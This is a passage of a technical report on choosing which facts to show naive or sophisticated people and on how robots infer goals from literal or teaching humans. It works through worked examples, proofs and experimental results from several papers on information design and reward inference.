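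Avoiding codes in this way can increase the risk for both types. When k = 1, the method selects its only feature before using any information about the case, so it can do no better than a fixed list. In the example with the licence and the reference, both types would have a risk of 0.21, compared with 0.126 for naive people and 0.063 for sophisticated people under the adaptive policy.

### The surprise and greedy rules

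When k is too large for enumeration, Guo and Spiess use faster rules that also aim to reduce naive risk. The surprise rule shows the k features that are furthest from their averages. For independent yes-or-no features under squared loss, this rule is naive-optimal, because hiding a feature with value xᵢ and probability pᵢ adds (xᵢ − pᵢ)² to the naive loss regardless of what else is shown. Showing the features with the largest values of (xᵢ − pᵢ)² therefore minimizes the loss.

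The greedy rule adds features to the screen one at a time, each time choosing the one that reduces the naive loss most. It stops when the screen is full or when no single addition would reduce the loss. With 43 features and k = 10, it tries at most 385 additions per case, while enumeration checks 2.7 billion sets. Unlike Oosterhuis and colleagues' method, it uses the hidden values at every step.

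The greedy rule sometimes stops early because a true fact can make a naive estimate worse. Suppose a third of applicants have only certificate A, a third have only B, and a third have neither. If the screen is blank, a naive manager estimates 1/3 for each certificate. For an applicant with neither, the loss is 2/9, or about 0.222. If the screen shows that A is missing, the manager raises the estimate for B to 1/2, and the loss is 0.25. So with room for one feature, the greedy rule leaves the screen blank for this applicant.

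But stopping early can also be a mistake. If the screen has room for two features, it could show that both certificates are missing, and the loss would be zero. The greedy rule stops before showing either fact, because adding just one makes the estimate worse, while the surprise rule shows both.

The surprise rule ignores correlations between features, so it works best when they are weak. Suppose that seeing up to k features never changes the expected value of another feature by more than ε, and that no feature has a range wider than w. Guo and Spiess prove that the rule's naive risk is then at most 2(d − k)(2wε + ε²) above the minimum. With 20 yes-or-no features, k = 5 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.6. For comparison, a blank screen would have a risk of 4.2 if each feature were present in 30% of cases.

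### Long lists of independent features

Guo and Spiess also calculate the risks for cases with a very large number of independent yes-or-no features. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, where p is at most 1/2, and the screen has room for a fraction α of the features, with α less than p. As the number of features grows, the average loss per feature approaches these limits:

- Fixed list, both types: (1 − α)p(1 − p)
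- Naive-optimal rule, naive people: αp(1 − p) + (p − α)(1 − p)
- Naive-optimal rule, sophisticated people: (p − α)(1 − p)

When p = 0.3 and α = 0.2, a fixed list hides 80% of the features. The average loss on each hidden feature is 0.21, so the risk is 0.168 for both types. The naive-optimal rule goes down the list and shows only the features that are present. Since 30% of them are present, it reaches the 20% limit two-thirds of the way down.

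A sophisticated person can work out every feature up to that point, because any the screen leaves out must be absent. They are uncertain only about the last third of the list, so their risk is 0.21/3 = 0.070. A naive person has the same loss on the last third. They also lose 0.09 on each absent feature in the first two-thirds, which adds 2/3 × 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.042 and brings their risk to 0.112.

As in the example with the licence and the reference, the fixed order helps only sophisticated people. If the tool instead chose at random among the features that are present, one hidden feature in eight would be present, and it could be anywhere on the list. The sophisticated risk would then be 0.8 × 1/8 × 7/8 = 0.0875, while the naive risk would still be 0.112.

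When the probabilities differ between features, the best fixed list contains the features that are hardest to guess, with probabilities near 1/2. The surprise rule instead mostly shows rare features that are present and common ones that are missing.

### A test on homes in Minneapolis–St. Paul

To test the rules on realistic data, Guo and Spiess used 1,521 owner-occupied homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area from the American Housing Survey. According to the Census Bureau's *Methodology*, this survey asks about housing quality and returns to the same homes every two years.

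Each home has 44 features, such as its size, number of bathrooms and neighbourhood rating. One of them is the owner's estimate of the home's market value, which the tool may not show. The human is a simulated buyer with a Gaussian prior, meaning one who expects the features to follow bell curves. Guo and Spiess took the averages and correlations for this prior from the same 1,521 homes. Half of the loss comes from the error in the logarithm of the home's value, and the other half from errors in the other features, with more weight on those that help predict the value. A blank screen has a loss of exactly 1.

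The table gives the average loss of a naive buyer:

| Features shown (k) | Best reported fixed list | Surprise rule | Greedy rule | Enumeration for each home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7616 | 0.9291 | 0.3917 | 0.3917 |
| 2 | 0.6484 | 0.6929 | 0.2920 | 0.2793 |
| 3 | 0.5754 | 0.6317 | 0.2494 | 0.2278 |
| 10 | 0.3851 | 0.4596 | 0.1603 | not calculated |

The greedy rule has less than half the loss of the fixed list at k = 10, and it comes within 10% of the optimum wherever Guo and Spiess could calculate the optimum. The surprise rule does worse than the best fixed list at every k they report. Many housing features are closely related, and this rule ignores how they affect the buyer's estimate of the value.

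If the screen shows all 43 permitted features, the loss is 0.2363, higher than the greedy rule's loss with only ten. The buyer then knows everything except the value, but those features explain only about half of its variation. When the greedy rule can show up to 43 features but may stop early, it shows a median of 25 and its loss is 0.1322. Guo and Spiess explain that features only weakly related to the value can add noise to the buyer's estimate.

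Suppose a home is worth $400,000, and the features on the screen lead a naive buyer to estimate $390,000. If the screen also shows that the heating system is old, the buyer may lower the estimate to $370,000. This fact improves most estimates, because homes with old heating are worth less on average, but it makes this one worse, so the greedy rule leaves it out.

The rule can do this only because it has access to the home's value. It checks how close each display would bring the buyer to that value, which the tool could simply show if the exercise allowed it. A tool with only the other 43 features could not detect that the heating was misleading in this case. Elsewhere in the paper, Guo and Spiess define the target as the best estimate of the value given the features. With that target and a correct prior, a buyer who saw all 43 features would make no error, so no shorter display could do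 better. Access to the value probably also explains part of the greedy rule's large lead over fixed lists.

### Sophisticated buyers on simulated and real homes

Guo and Spiess then tested whether sophisticated buyers would do better than naive ones, as the sophistication ordering predicts. There is no simple formula for the sophisticated estimate, so they calculated it by simulation. They drew 100,000 artificial homes from the Gaussian prior, rounded the features to values that occur in the survey, and applied the highlighting rule to each home. They grouped the homes that produced the same screen. A sophisticated buyer's estimate for a screen is the average of the hidden features across the homes in its group.

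They applied these estimates to the same artificial homes, to 10,000 new artificial homes and to the real ones. Under the greedy rule, the losses were:

| Homes | Naive, k = 1 | Sophisticated, k = 1 | Naive, k = 3 | Sophisticated, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 100,000 artificial homes | 0.4221 | 0.3407 | 0.2750 | 0.1070 |
| 10,000 new artificial homes | 0.4170 | 0.3389 | 0.2710 | 0.2293 |
| 1,521 real homes | 0.3917 | 0.4393 | 0.2494 | 0.2637 |

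Sophisticated buyers do better on both sets of artificial homes, but the result for the same homes at k = 3 overstates their advantage. With three features on the screen, many groups contain only a few homes, so the group average partly fits the individual homes it is supposed to predict. Most of the advantage disappears on new homes, and under the surprise rule at k = 3 sophisticated buyers do worse there, with a loss of 0.6684 against 0.6252 for naive buyers.

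On the real homes, sophisticated buyers do slightly worse than naive ones under the greedy rule. The proof of the ordering excludes this result only if the buyers' prior is correct. Guo and Spiess conclude that real homes do not follow the Gaussian prior closely enough, and add that overfitting, the memorising just described, may also play a part. The results at k = 1 support the first explanation. In that case, sophisticated buyers have almost the same advantage on new artificial homes as on the original ones, so overfitting can hardly matter, yet they do worse than naive buyers on the real homes.

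A wrong prior can distort the sophisticated estimate more than the naive one because the sophisticated estimate uses more of the prior. The naive estimate depends only on averages and correlations, which come from the real homes. A sophisticated buyer also infers something from the fact that the screen leaves out each missing feature. This requires knowing which combinations of features are common, and bell curves may describe those combinations badly.

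Both buyers in this exercise are formulas, not people, and the sophisticated one reasons perfectly from a prior that is somewhat wrong. The reversal therefore does not show that people who think about why a tool chose certain facts would value homes less accurately.

It does affect the worst-case objective. At k = 1, the greedy rule is exactly naive-optimal, but its risk is 0.4393 for sophisticated buyers and 0.3917 for naive ones. The condition R^S(σ^N) ≤ R^N(σ^N) therefore fails, and some other policy may have a lower worst-case risk. Because every policy has a naive risk of at least 0.3917, the greedy rule's worst-case risk is at most 0.048 above the minimum. The best fixed list has a worst-case risk of 0.7616.

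## Robots that learn goals from people who may or may not be teaching

A designer faces a similar choice when people supply the information and a machine interprets it. Engineers often find it hard to write down exactly what a robot should do, so some let the robot infer its goal from human demonstrations. Some people just do the task in front of the robot, while others know the robot is learning and change what they do to make the goal clearer. The designer must choose one way to interpret demonstrations without knowing which kind of person will give them.

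Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person who just pursues the goal a "literal" human, H₀, and a person who acts to teach the goal a "pedagogic" human, H₁. The literal robot, R₀, interprets every demonstration as if it came from a literal human. The pedagogic robot, R₁, interprets every demonstration as if the human were trying to teach a literal robot. Milli and Dragan ask which assumption does less harm when it is wrong.

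### The grass and the pavement

In their example, a person can reach a destination across the grass or along the pavement, and both routes are equally good. The robot knows that the pavement is fine but not whether the grass is off limits. If it is, both types of human take the pavement. If it isn't, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed.

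Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that walking on the grass is fine, and then sees someone take the pavement. A literal human would take the pavement every time if the grass were off limits and half the time if it were fine, so the literal robot lowers the probability to 1/3. A pedagogic human would have crossed the grass if it were fine, so the pedagogic robot lowers the probability to 0.

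Either robot can be wrong about the human. The literal robot infers too little from a pedagogic human, whose choice of the pavement proves that the grass is off limits. If the human is literal, the pedagogic robot infers too much and can become certain of something false. We can compare these errors by taking the squared error of each robot's probability that the grass is off limits, averaged over the cases where it is and where it isn't. Milli and Dragan's example does not include this scoring.

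| Human | Robot | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.056 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.167 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

The last figure is the highest because in a quarter of all cases a literal human walks on the pavement even though the grass beside it is fine to walk on, and the pedagogic robot is then as wrong as it can be.

### A ranking for every cooperative task

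Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order in any common-payoff game, meaning any task where the human and the robot share a payoff. The payoff U(H, R) might be the accuracy of the robot's inference or the value of what it does next. Higher payoffs are better, so an error counts as a negative payoff.

The proof uses two definitions. A best response to a human H is a robot policy BR(H) that does at least as well with that human as any other robot policy would:

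U(H, BR(H)) ≥ U(H, R) for every R

An improving response to the literal robot is a human policy IR(R₀) that does at least as well with that robot as the literal human does:

U(IR(R₀), R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀)

The second definition is much less demanding. People can teach clumsily and miss the most informative demonstration, as long as trying to teach doesn't give worse results than not trying.

Each robot is a best response to the human it assumes, so R₀ = BR(H₀) and R₁ = BR(H₁). The pedagogic human is an improving response to the literal robot, so H₁ = IR(R₀). The ranking is

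U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

and each inequality takes one step:

1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to the pedagogic human and R₀ is just another robot policy.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because the pedagogic human improves on the literal one when paired with R₀.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to the literal human.

A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. Milli and Dragan had expected the better pairing to depend on the task.

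### The literal robot has the best worst case

The ranking compares only two robots, but the same assumptions imply that no robot policy has a higher worst-case payoff than R₀. This deduction is original to this report. It uses the weaker condition from the highlighting problem, with the literal human in place of the naive one. No robot does better than R₀ with literal humans, and pedagogic humans do at least as well with R₀ as literal ones do.

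The stronger condition, that pedagogic humans do at least as well with every robot, can fail. A faulty robot might conclude that the grass is fine when it sees someone on the pavement, and off limits when it sees someone on the grass. It is always wrong about pedagogic humans, so its average error with them is 1. With literal humans its error is 0.75, because some of them take the pavement when the grass is fine. R₀ still has the best worst case, since the weaker condition only requires pedagogic humans to do well with R₀.

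A designer who knows the share λ of pedagogic humans can do better on average. When the human chooses the pavement, the best robot for a mixed population lowers its probability that the grass is fine to (1 − λ)/(3 − λ), which falls from 1/3 to 0 as λ rises from 0 to 1. When λ = 0.5, this probability is 0.2 and the robot's average error is 0.10, compared with 0.111 for the literal robot and 0.125 for the pedagogic robot.

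### A test with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on human data from an experiment that Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Showing versus Doing*, first presented at a conference in 2016. Sixty people recruited online moved across small grids of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours could be safe or dangerous, which gave eight possible reward functions, and participants lost 2 points for each step on a dangerous colour. They knew which colours were safe and earned two cents a point.

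In the literal condition, people earned points only for their own moves. In the pedagogic condition, they also earned the points another person scored on a different grid after watching them. People in the pedagogic condition visited a wider variety of safe colours and revisited tiles more often, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10 in the literal condition. Teaching lost them almost no points, because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, and Ho and colleagues found no difference in the points the two groups won.

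Milli and Dragan gave both robots the demonstrations. Each robot picked the most probable of the eight reward functions, and the researchers measured how often it was right. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot was significantly less accurate with people in the literal condition than the literal robot was with people in the pedagogic condition.

The literal robot also did slightly better with people who were teaching, even though the theory predicts that the pedagogic robot should do best with them. This difference was not statistically significant, but the designer still had no reason to prefer the pedagogic robot for either group. The result was surprising because the pedagogic robot used a leading model from cognitive science, with parameters that earlier researchers had chosen to match these same demonstrations. When Milli and Dragan replaced the real people with simulated ones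 who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better with teachers, as expected.

The worst-case result depends on teaching being helpful to a literal robot, and the data do support that condition. Ho and colleagues also found that a standard learning algorithm, which assumes people are simply doing the task, recovered the true rewards more accurately from people who were showing how to do it than from people who were just doing it.

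### People who were asked to teach but didn't

One possible explanation is that some people in the pedagogic condition behaved literally. Milli and Dragan checked which model fitted each person better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people in the literal condition, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those in the pedagogic condition. When they simulated a population in which 70% of people taught and the rest were literal, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

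Another model lets each person switch between the two ways of acting from one step to the next. The best single estimate was that people chose half of their steps pedagogically, and the pedagogic robot was still 97% accurate with simulated people who all did so. But estimates for individuals varied widely and tended to cluster around two values. When the simulation used those estimates, accuracy again fell to 90%. As with the partly naive managers discussed earlier, the average leaves out differences between people that affect the result.

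These mixtures explain only part of the pedagogic robot's poor performance. They lower its accuracy by about ten percentage points, which would still leave it ahead of the literal robot. A designer who believed the two-type model and set λ to 0.7 would therefore choose the pedagogic robot but gain nothing from it with these real people. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal robot is less sensitive to these departures. The theorem can't establish this because it covers only the two types.

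### Better predictions can lead to worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried giving the pedagogic robot a more realistic model, in which people switch between steps. This model predicted behaviour much better than either pure model, but it did not improve the robot's inferences. They point out that predicting what someone will do given their goal is a different task from inferring the goal from what they did.

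They show this with a small example. There are two goals, A and B, and three possible actions. The data contain nine observations, and two models try to describe them:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations with goal A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Observations with goal B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, goal A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Accurate model, goal B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Distorted model, goal B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

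The accurate model matches the observed frequencies exactly and gives the nine actions four times the probability that the distorted model does. But the robot has to infer goals from actions. Under both models, action 1 proves that the goal is A and action 3 proves that it is B, so only the three observations of action 2 matter.

Suppose the robot starts by treating the goals as equally likely. Under the accurate model, action 2 tells it nothing, so it gives the true goals of those three observations a joint probability of (1/2)³ = 0.125. Under the distorted model, action 2 makes goal B twice as likely as goal A. One of the three observations came from goal A and two from goal B, so the joint probability is 1/3 × (2/3)² = 0.148. The distorted model predicts worse and infers better. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result, but only two of these observations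 came from goal B.)

The reversal here depends on the robot's prior, which treats goals A and B as equally common although B is twice as common in the data. The distorted model happens to compensate for this error. With the right prior, the accurate model would score 0.148 and the distorted one 0.128. A reversal can also occur with a correct prior if both models are wrong in different ways. For example, a model might capture people's habit of turning left first but be wrong about how they treat dangerous colours. The habit helps predict many steps but gives no information about the tiles.

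In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) found something similar on a much larger scale. They trained AI assistants to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling the assistants which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses the person had in mind. The training required a model of the human, and they compared eight. The model that predicted people's moves most accurately only imitated recorded players. When it built a house by itself, its small errors accumulated, and after 20 minutes it had finished 71% of the house, compared with 95% for real people. Models that combined imitation with planning predicted moves slightly less accurately, but they built at about the human pace and produced the best assistants.

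Prediction still mattered in choosing a model of people. Models that assumed people were nearly perfect planners were far worse at predicting moves, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not choose them. Real players rated the final assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained mainly by imitation.

### How much damage a wrong model does

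In simulations reported in *Human irrationality* (2021), the harm from assuming the wrong kind of human was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small nearby reward because they overlook a larger one further away. A robot that assumes they considered both will infer that the nearby reward is almost as good.

Some wrong assumptions are worse than others, as Milli and Dragan argued. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person had. Suppose a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices. In the most extreme cases, the robot takes a person's choice as evidence for the opposite of what they want.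 The paper suggests that designers could deliberately err towards the less harmful kinds of mistake, as they do when they choose the literal robot.

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that an adversary can construct slight biases in behaviour that make the inferred goal arbitrarily wrong. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred goal is at most proportional to the error in the human model. This is compatible with Milli and Dragan's example, because a better model lowers the upper limit on the error, but the actual error can still rise while staying below that limit.

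Mistakes about how consistently people act may be less serious. Many models assume that the probability of a person choosing an option rises exponentially with the option's value multiplied by a consistency parameter. In these models, someone half as consistent as the robot assumes behaves exactly like someone with the same priorities held half as strongly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small mismatch does little harm. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying this parameter between judgements when training AI on people's preferences, so that the judgements most likely to reflect bias count for less.

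### The case for the pedagogic robot

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) challenge the preference for literal robots. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes and have already stacked two blocks. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human places a block, then the robot places the last one. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong block loses one.

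Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that the human wants the wide shape, and the human places a block at the side. A literal human always does this for the wide shape and half the time for the tall one, so the literal robot's probability rises only to 1/3. The robot then puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If a human who wants the wide shape puts their own block on top instead, the robot puts the last one at the side and again completes the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, because the human has no way to correct it.

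The pedagogic robot, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call "pragmatic", avoids the problem. A human who wants the tall shape loses nothing by starting with the top block, so starting with the side block can signal the wide shape. The pragmatic robot interprets the first block this way and builds the right shape whatever probability it started with. The researchers prove that this approach gives the best possible result whenever people can signal each goal without sacrificing anything.

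Their result does not contradict Milli and Dragan's theorem. The table gives the average points in the block example, calculated from their payoffs:

| Human | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal, wants the wide shape | 0 | 2 |
| Literal, wants the tall shape | 2 | 1 |
| Pedagogic, wants the wide shape | 0 | 2 |
| Pedagogic, wants the tall shape | 2 | 2 |
| Average for literal humans | 1.6 | 1.2 |
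| Average for pedagogic humans | 1.6 | 2 |

The averages assume that people want the tall shape four times as often as the wide one. The literal robot has the better worst case across types, 1.6 against 1.2, as the theorem requires, but it achieves this by always failing the minority who want the wide shape. The pragmatic robot is better in the worst combination of type and goal, with a minimum of 1 compared with 0 for the literal robot. It also has the higher average once more than half of people are pedagogic. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their results by calculation, not with human participants, so nobody knows how readily people would adopt the convention.

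Language provides further evidence against literal interpretation. People leave out words when they expect the listener to fill them in. The assistant in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) resolved such gaps by combining people's instructions with their actions, and it identified their goals much more accurately than systems that followed instructions literally. In simulations, *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) found that explicit, literal language helps every learner, but that learners need to reason about a speaker who relies on context.

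The theorem assumes that teachers adapt to a literal robot. But a speaker who shortens an instruction is adapting to a listener who can infer what was left out, and a literal listener may do worse with this speaker than with one who spells everything out. If so, the second inequality in the ranking fails, and the literal robot may no longer have the best worst-case performance.

### Adapting to people, or training them

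A machine that could recognise each person's type would not need to make the same assumption about everyone. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether three language models released in 2025 could do this. The models followed building instructions from two simulated speakers, who both sometimes left out a colour or a number. Context always supplied the detail the pragmatic speaker left out, but it suggested the wrong detail in 8 of the literal speaker's 12 incomplete instructions. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a clarifying question lost 5. Asking was worthwhile if the chance of error was above 1/4, which was true only for the literal speaker's incomplete instructions.

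| Model | Questions to pragmatic speaker | Questions to literal speaker | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

In a separate test, GPT and Gemini reported clearly lower confidence with the literal speaker, so they distinguished the two speakers, but they barely changed how often they asked questions. In a similar task, people who asked any questions did so on 27.5% of trials with the pragmatic speaker and 37.1% with the literal one. In theory, a human and an assistant can also adapt to each other. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives methods for both to learn nearly optimal behaviour over repeated interactions.

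Milli and Dragan suggested helping people to teach instead of making robots more pedagogic. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with people who compared pairs of simulated journeys so that an algorithm could learn from their preferences. After people were trained to judge journeys by the rule the algorithm assumed, their answers fit that rule much better. But when they applied their training to a new task, the benefit disappeared for one of the rules tested, possibly because they were tired.

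In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) found longer-lasting effects. They had 20 beginners show a robot that learns by imitation how to pick up blocks. Half practised with a headset that showed them a good path, grip and speed, and half practised without this guidance. Everyone then gave 30 new demonstrations unaided. Although all of these completed the task, robots that learned from the guided group succeeded more often, by 63 percentage points on average. Two months later, without further practice, the guided group's robots were still ahead by 24 points on a task with an obstacle and by 39 points on picking up fruit. The robot was the same for both groups and did not need information about whether anyone was trying to teach it.

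## When naive people are not the worst case

The proof that sophisticated people do at least as well on average as naive ones assumes that they want what the designer wants, start from the correct prior P and know the policy σ. The model also assumes that people see nothing but the screen, always take the action that looks best to them, and do not affect one another. Without these assumptions, naive people may not do worst. The naive-optimal policy σ^N can still be minimax, because it is enough that no other type does worse than naive people under σ^N itself.

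### A seller who only wants a sale

Suppose the designer is a seller whose loss is 0 if a customer buys and 1 if they don't, whatever the product's quality. The product is good or bad with equal probability, and the seller decides in advance which news to disclose.

If buyers buy only when they think the chance of good quality is at least 40%, the seller might disclose only good news. Naive buyers who hear nothing still think the chance is 50%, so they always buy. Sophisticated buyers know that silence means bad quality, so they buy only half the time. The seller's risk is therefore higher with sophisticated buyers (R^S = 0.5) than with naive ones (R^N = 0), the reverse of the usual order.

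If buyers need at least a 60% chance of good quality and the seller discloses only bad news, naive buyers never buy, because they still put that chance at 50% when the seller says nothing. Sophisticated buyers infer from the seller's silence that quality is good, so they buy half the time. This gives R^N = 1 and R^S = 0.5, so naive buyers are again the worst case.

These are the seller's losses, but the proof still applies to the buyers' own losses, because sophisticated buyers act on correct beliefs to get what they want. When the seller discloses only good news in the 40% case, naive buyers end up with a bad product half the time and sophisticated buyers never do.

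A seller who plans for the worst case can still design for naive buyers in both cases. In the 40% case, the seller should disclose nothing, and everyone will buy. Disclosing only good news is also optimal when buyers are naive, but it does not minimize the worst-case risk. In the 60% case, disclosing only good news gives a risk of 0.5 for both types of buyer, and no policy has a lower risk with naive buyers.

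With more features, designing for naive buyers can be a mistake. Suppose a product has three features, each independently good with probability 1/2. The seller can show one, and customers buy if they expect at least two good features. A naive buyer who sees one good feature expects 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2 and buys, so a seller facing only naive buyers does best by showing a good feature whenever there is one. The seller then loses a naive buyer only when all three features are bad, which happens one time in eight.

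Suppose the seller shows the first good feature on the list. A sophisticated buyer who sees feature 1 learns nothing about the other two, and buys. One who sees feature 2 knows that feature 1 is bad, expects only 1.5 good features and doesn't buy. One who sees feature 3 knows that the other two are bad and doesn't buy either. Sophisticated buyers buy half the time, and no other rule for choosing which good feature to show would persuade them more often.

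The seller can do better by changing one case. If feature 2 is the only good one, the seller shows that feature 1 is bad. Naive buyers then don't buy. But feature 2 now appears on the screen only when feature 3 is also good, so sophisticated buyers who see it will buy.

| Policy | R^N | R^S | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the first good feature | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shows that feature 1 is bad when only feature 2 is good | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

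Here the seller lowers the worst-case risk by withholding good news that naive buyers would have believed.

Naivety can also help the naive person. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews*, a 2024 paper on persuasion, considers a receiver who misjudges how two issues are connected. The sender gains at the receiver's expense if the receiver overestimates how often both parties prefer the same action, but the receiver gains instead if they underestimate it.

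The conflict may matter less when a case has many features. In *The Value of Context* (2024), a sender sees all the features and chooses which ones to show a naive evaluator. The sender has little influence, because the information that any available selection can convey shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows.

Competition between sellers, or between advocates, can also protect naive people. Cao and Sun study an audience that averages the evidence it sees. In their example, a fifth of all observations equal 9 and the rest equal 4, so the correct average is 5. An advocate who wants a high answer shows only 9s, and an opponent who wants a low answer shows only 4s. If both get equal space and can choose what to show, the audience's average is 6.5.

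Suppose instead that an institution assigns each observation its own space, which stays empty if the advocate withholds the observation. One advocate fills a fifth of their spaces with 9s, and the other fills four-fifths with 4s. Because both have the same number of observations, the audience sees 9s and 4s in their true proportions and gets an average of 5. Cao and Sun prove that equal space leads to the correct answer in the limit, as both advocates draw more observations from the same population. A sophisticated audience could not improve on that answer.

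### Users who understand the message but choose erratically

A person can draw the right conclusion from a display and still act on it inconsistently. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that wants users to accept offers, such as trips for drivers or products for shoppers. All users update their beliefs correctly, but they differ in how reliably they choose the better option.

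The model, called quantal response, comes from game theory. If x is how much a user expects to lose by accepting an offer, with gains counted as negative losses, the user accepts with probability

W(x) = 1/(1 + e^(βx))

The number β measures how rational a user is. A user with β = 0 picks either option with equal probability, and one with infinite β always picks the better option. In between, users are more likely to accept offers that are better for them.

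If every user is fully rational, it is optimal for the platform to put a single badge on all sufficiently good offers and describe the others individually. The platform extends the badge to some offers that users would reject if they knew the details, until a badged offer is only just worth accepting on average. Feng and colleagues show that a badge is still optimal for any known β, but that when users are less rational it should never cover more offers and should often cover fewer.

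The reason is that W is an S-curve. Where users gain by accepting (x below 0), the curve is concave, so the platform gets more acceptances by grouping offers together than by describing each one separately. Where users lose by accepting, the curve is convex, and describing offers separately gets more acceptances. The platform therefore puts the badge on all the good offers. Including bad offers makes the badge cover more offers but also makes it less persuasive, and the best badge balances these two effects.

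The same kind of policy is optimal when β is unknown. Feng and colleagues consider three goals for the platform: maximizing its lowest payoff at any β, maximizing the lowest fraction it gets of the best payoff available at each β, and minimizing the largest shortfall from that best payoff (minimax regret). They imagine an adversary who draws β at random. The average of several S-curves that all bend at x = 0 is another S-curve, so a badge is the platform's best response to the adversary.

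That alone does not prove that one badge is optimal against an adversary, because a random mixture of two badges is not itself a badge. Feng and colleagues solve this by describing each badge by the share q of offers it covers. Against any random choice of β, the platform's payoff rises with q up to a peak and then falls. They can therefore use a minimax theorem to show that a single value of q is optimal.

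Under the criterion based on fractions, a platform that uses the best badge for fully rational users always gets at least 50% of what it could have got by knowing β. Users who are not fully rational still accept at least half of the badged offers under this policy, and no policy could make them accept more than all of them. With a badge designed for unknown rationality, the guarantee rises to 89.96%. Both figures are exact because some problems reach them.

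In one example, a platform chooses which products get a badge. Two-thirds of the products are worth 1 to the user and the rest are worth −2, so the average is 0. A platform that expects fully rational users puts the badge on everything. In the model, those users are indifferent but still buy. Everyone else buys only half the time, although very responsive users would buy nearly everything if the badge were slightly narrower. The robust badge covers about 90% of products, leaving out about three in ten of the bad ones. With it, the platform sells 10% less to fully rational users but avoids the much larger loss with other users.

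### Which level of rationality is the worst

If a policy is judged by its lowest payoff, the worst value of β depends on whether users would gain or lose on average by accepting every offer. A user with β = 0 accepts half of all offers whatever the platform discloses, so no policy can guarantee more than 50%.

If users would gain or break even on average by accepting, the platform can guarantee an acceptance rate of exactly 50% by putting the badge on everything, because every user then accepts at least half the time. The worst case is the user who chooses completely at random.

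If users would lose on average by accepting, random choosers are no longer the worst case. When β is small, W(x) is approximately 1/2 − βx/4. Beliefs average out to the prior, so the average of x over all messages is the same under every policy, and here it is positive. Slightly responsive users therefore accept fewer than half of all offers whatever the platform discloses, while random choosers accept half.

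For example, suppose half of all products are good and worth 2 to the user, and the other half are bad and worth −3. A fully rational user then needs a 60% chance of good quality to buy, like the buyers in the earlier example. The badge that does best in the worst case covers about 57% of products: all the good ones and about 14% of the bad ones. With this badge, users who choose at random buy 50% of products and fully rational users buy 57%. The worst case lies between these extremes, at β of about 0.56, where users buy only about 46% of products. These users would buy 75% of products they knew to be good and 16% of those they knew to be bad.

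Such users can also be worse off with more information. In an example from Feng and colleagues, accepting one kind of offer is worth 5 and accepting another is worth 3. If a badge covers both kinds, a user with a certain β accepts 94% of badged offers. If the platform reveals each offer's kind, the user accepts 97% of the better kind but only 89% of the other, and gains slightly less on average.

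The guarantees require that the platform's payoff depend only on whether users accept. Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, proved that if the payoff also depends on which offer the user accepts and β is completely unknown, there may be no policy that guarantees any fixed fraction of the best payoff, even with only two kinds of offer. In a highlighting problem the designer's loss depends on the case, so the 89.96% guarantee does not apply. But the impossibility result allows the platform's interests to conflict with the user's, so it may not apply to a designer who shares the user's goal.

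### A person who fills gaps with the most likely value

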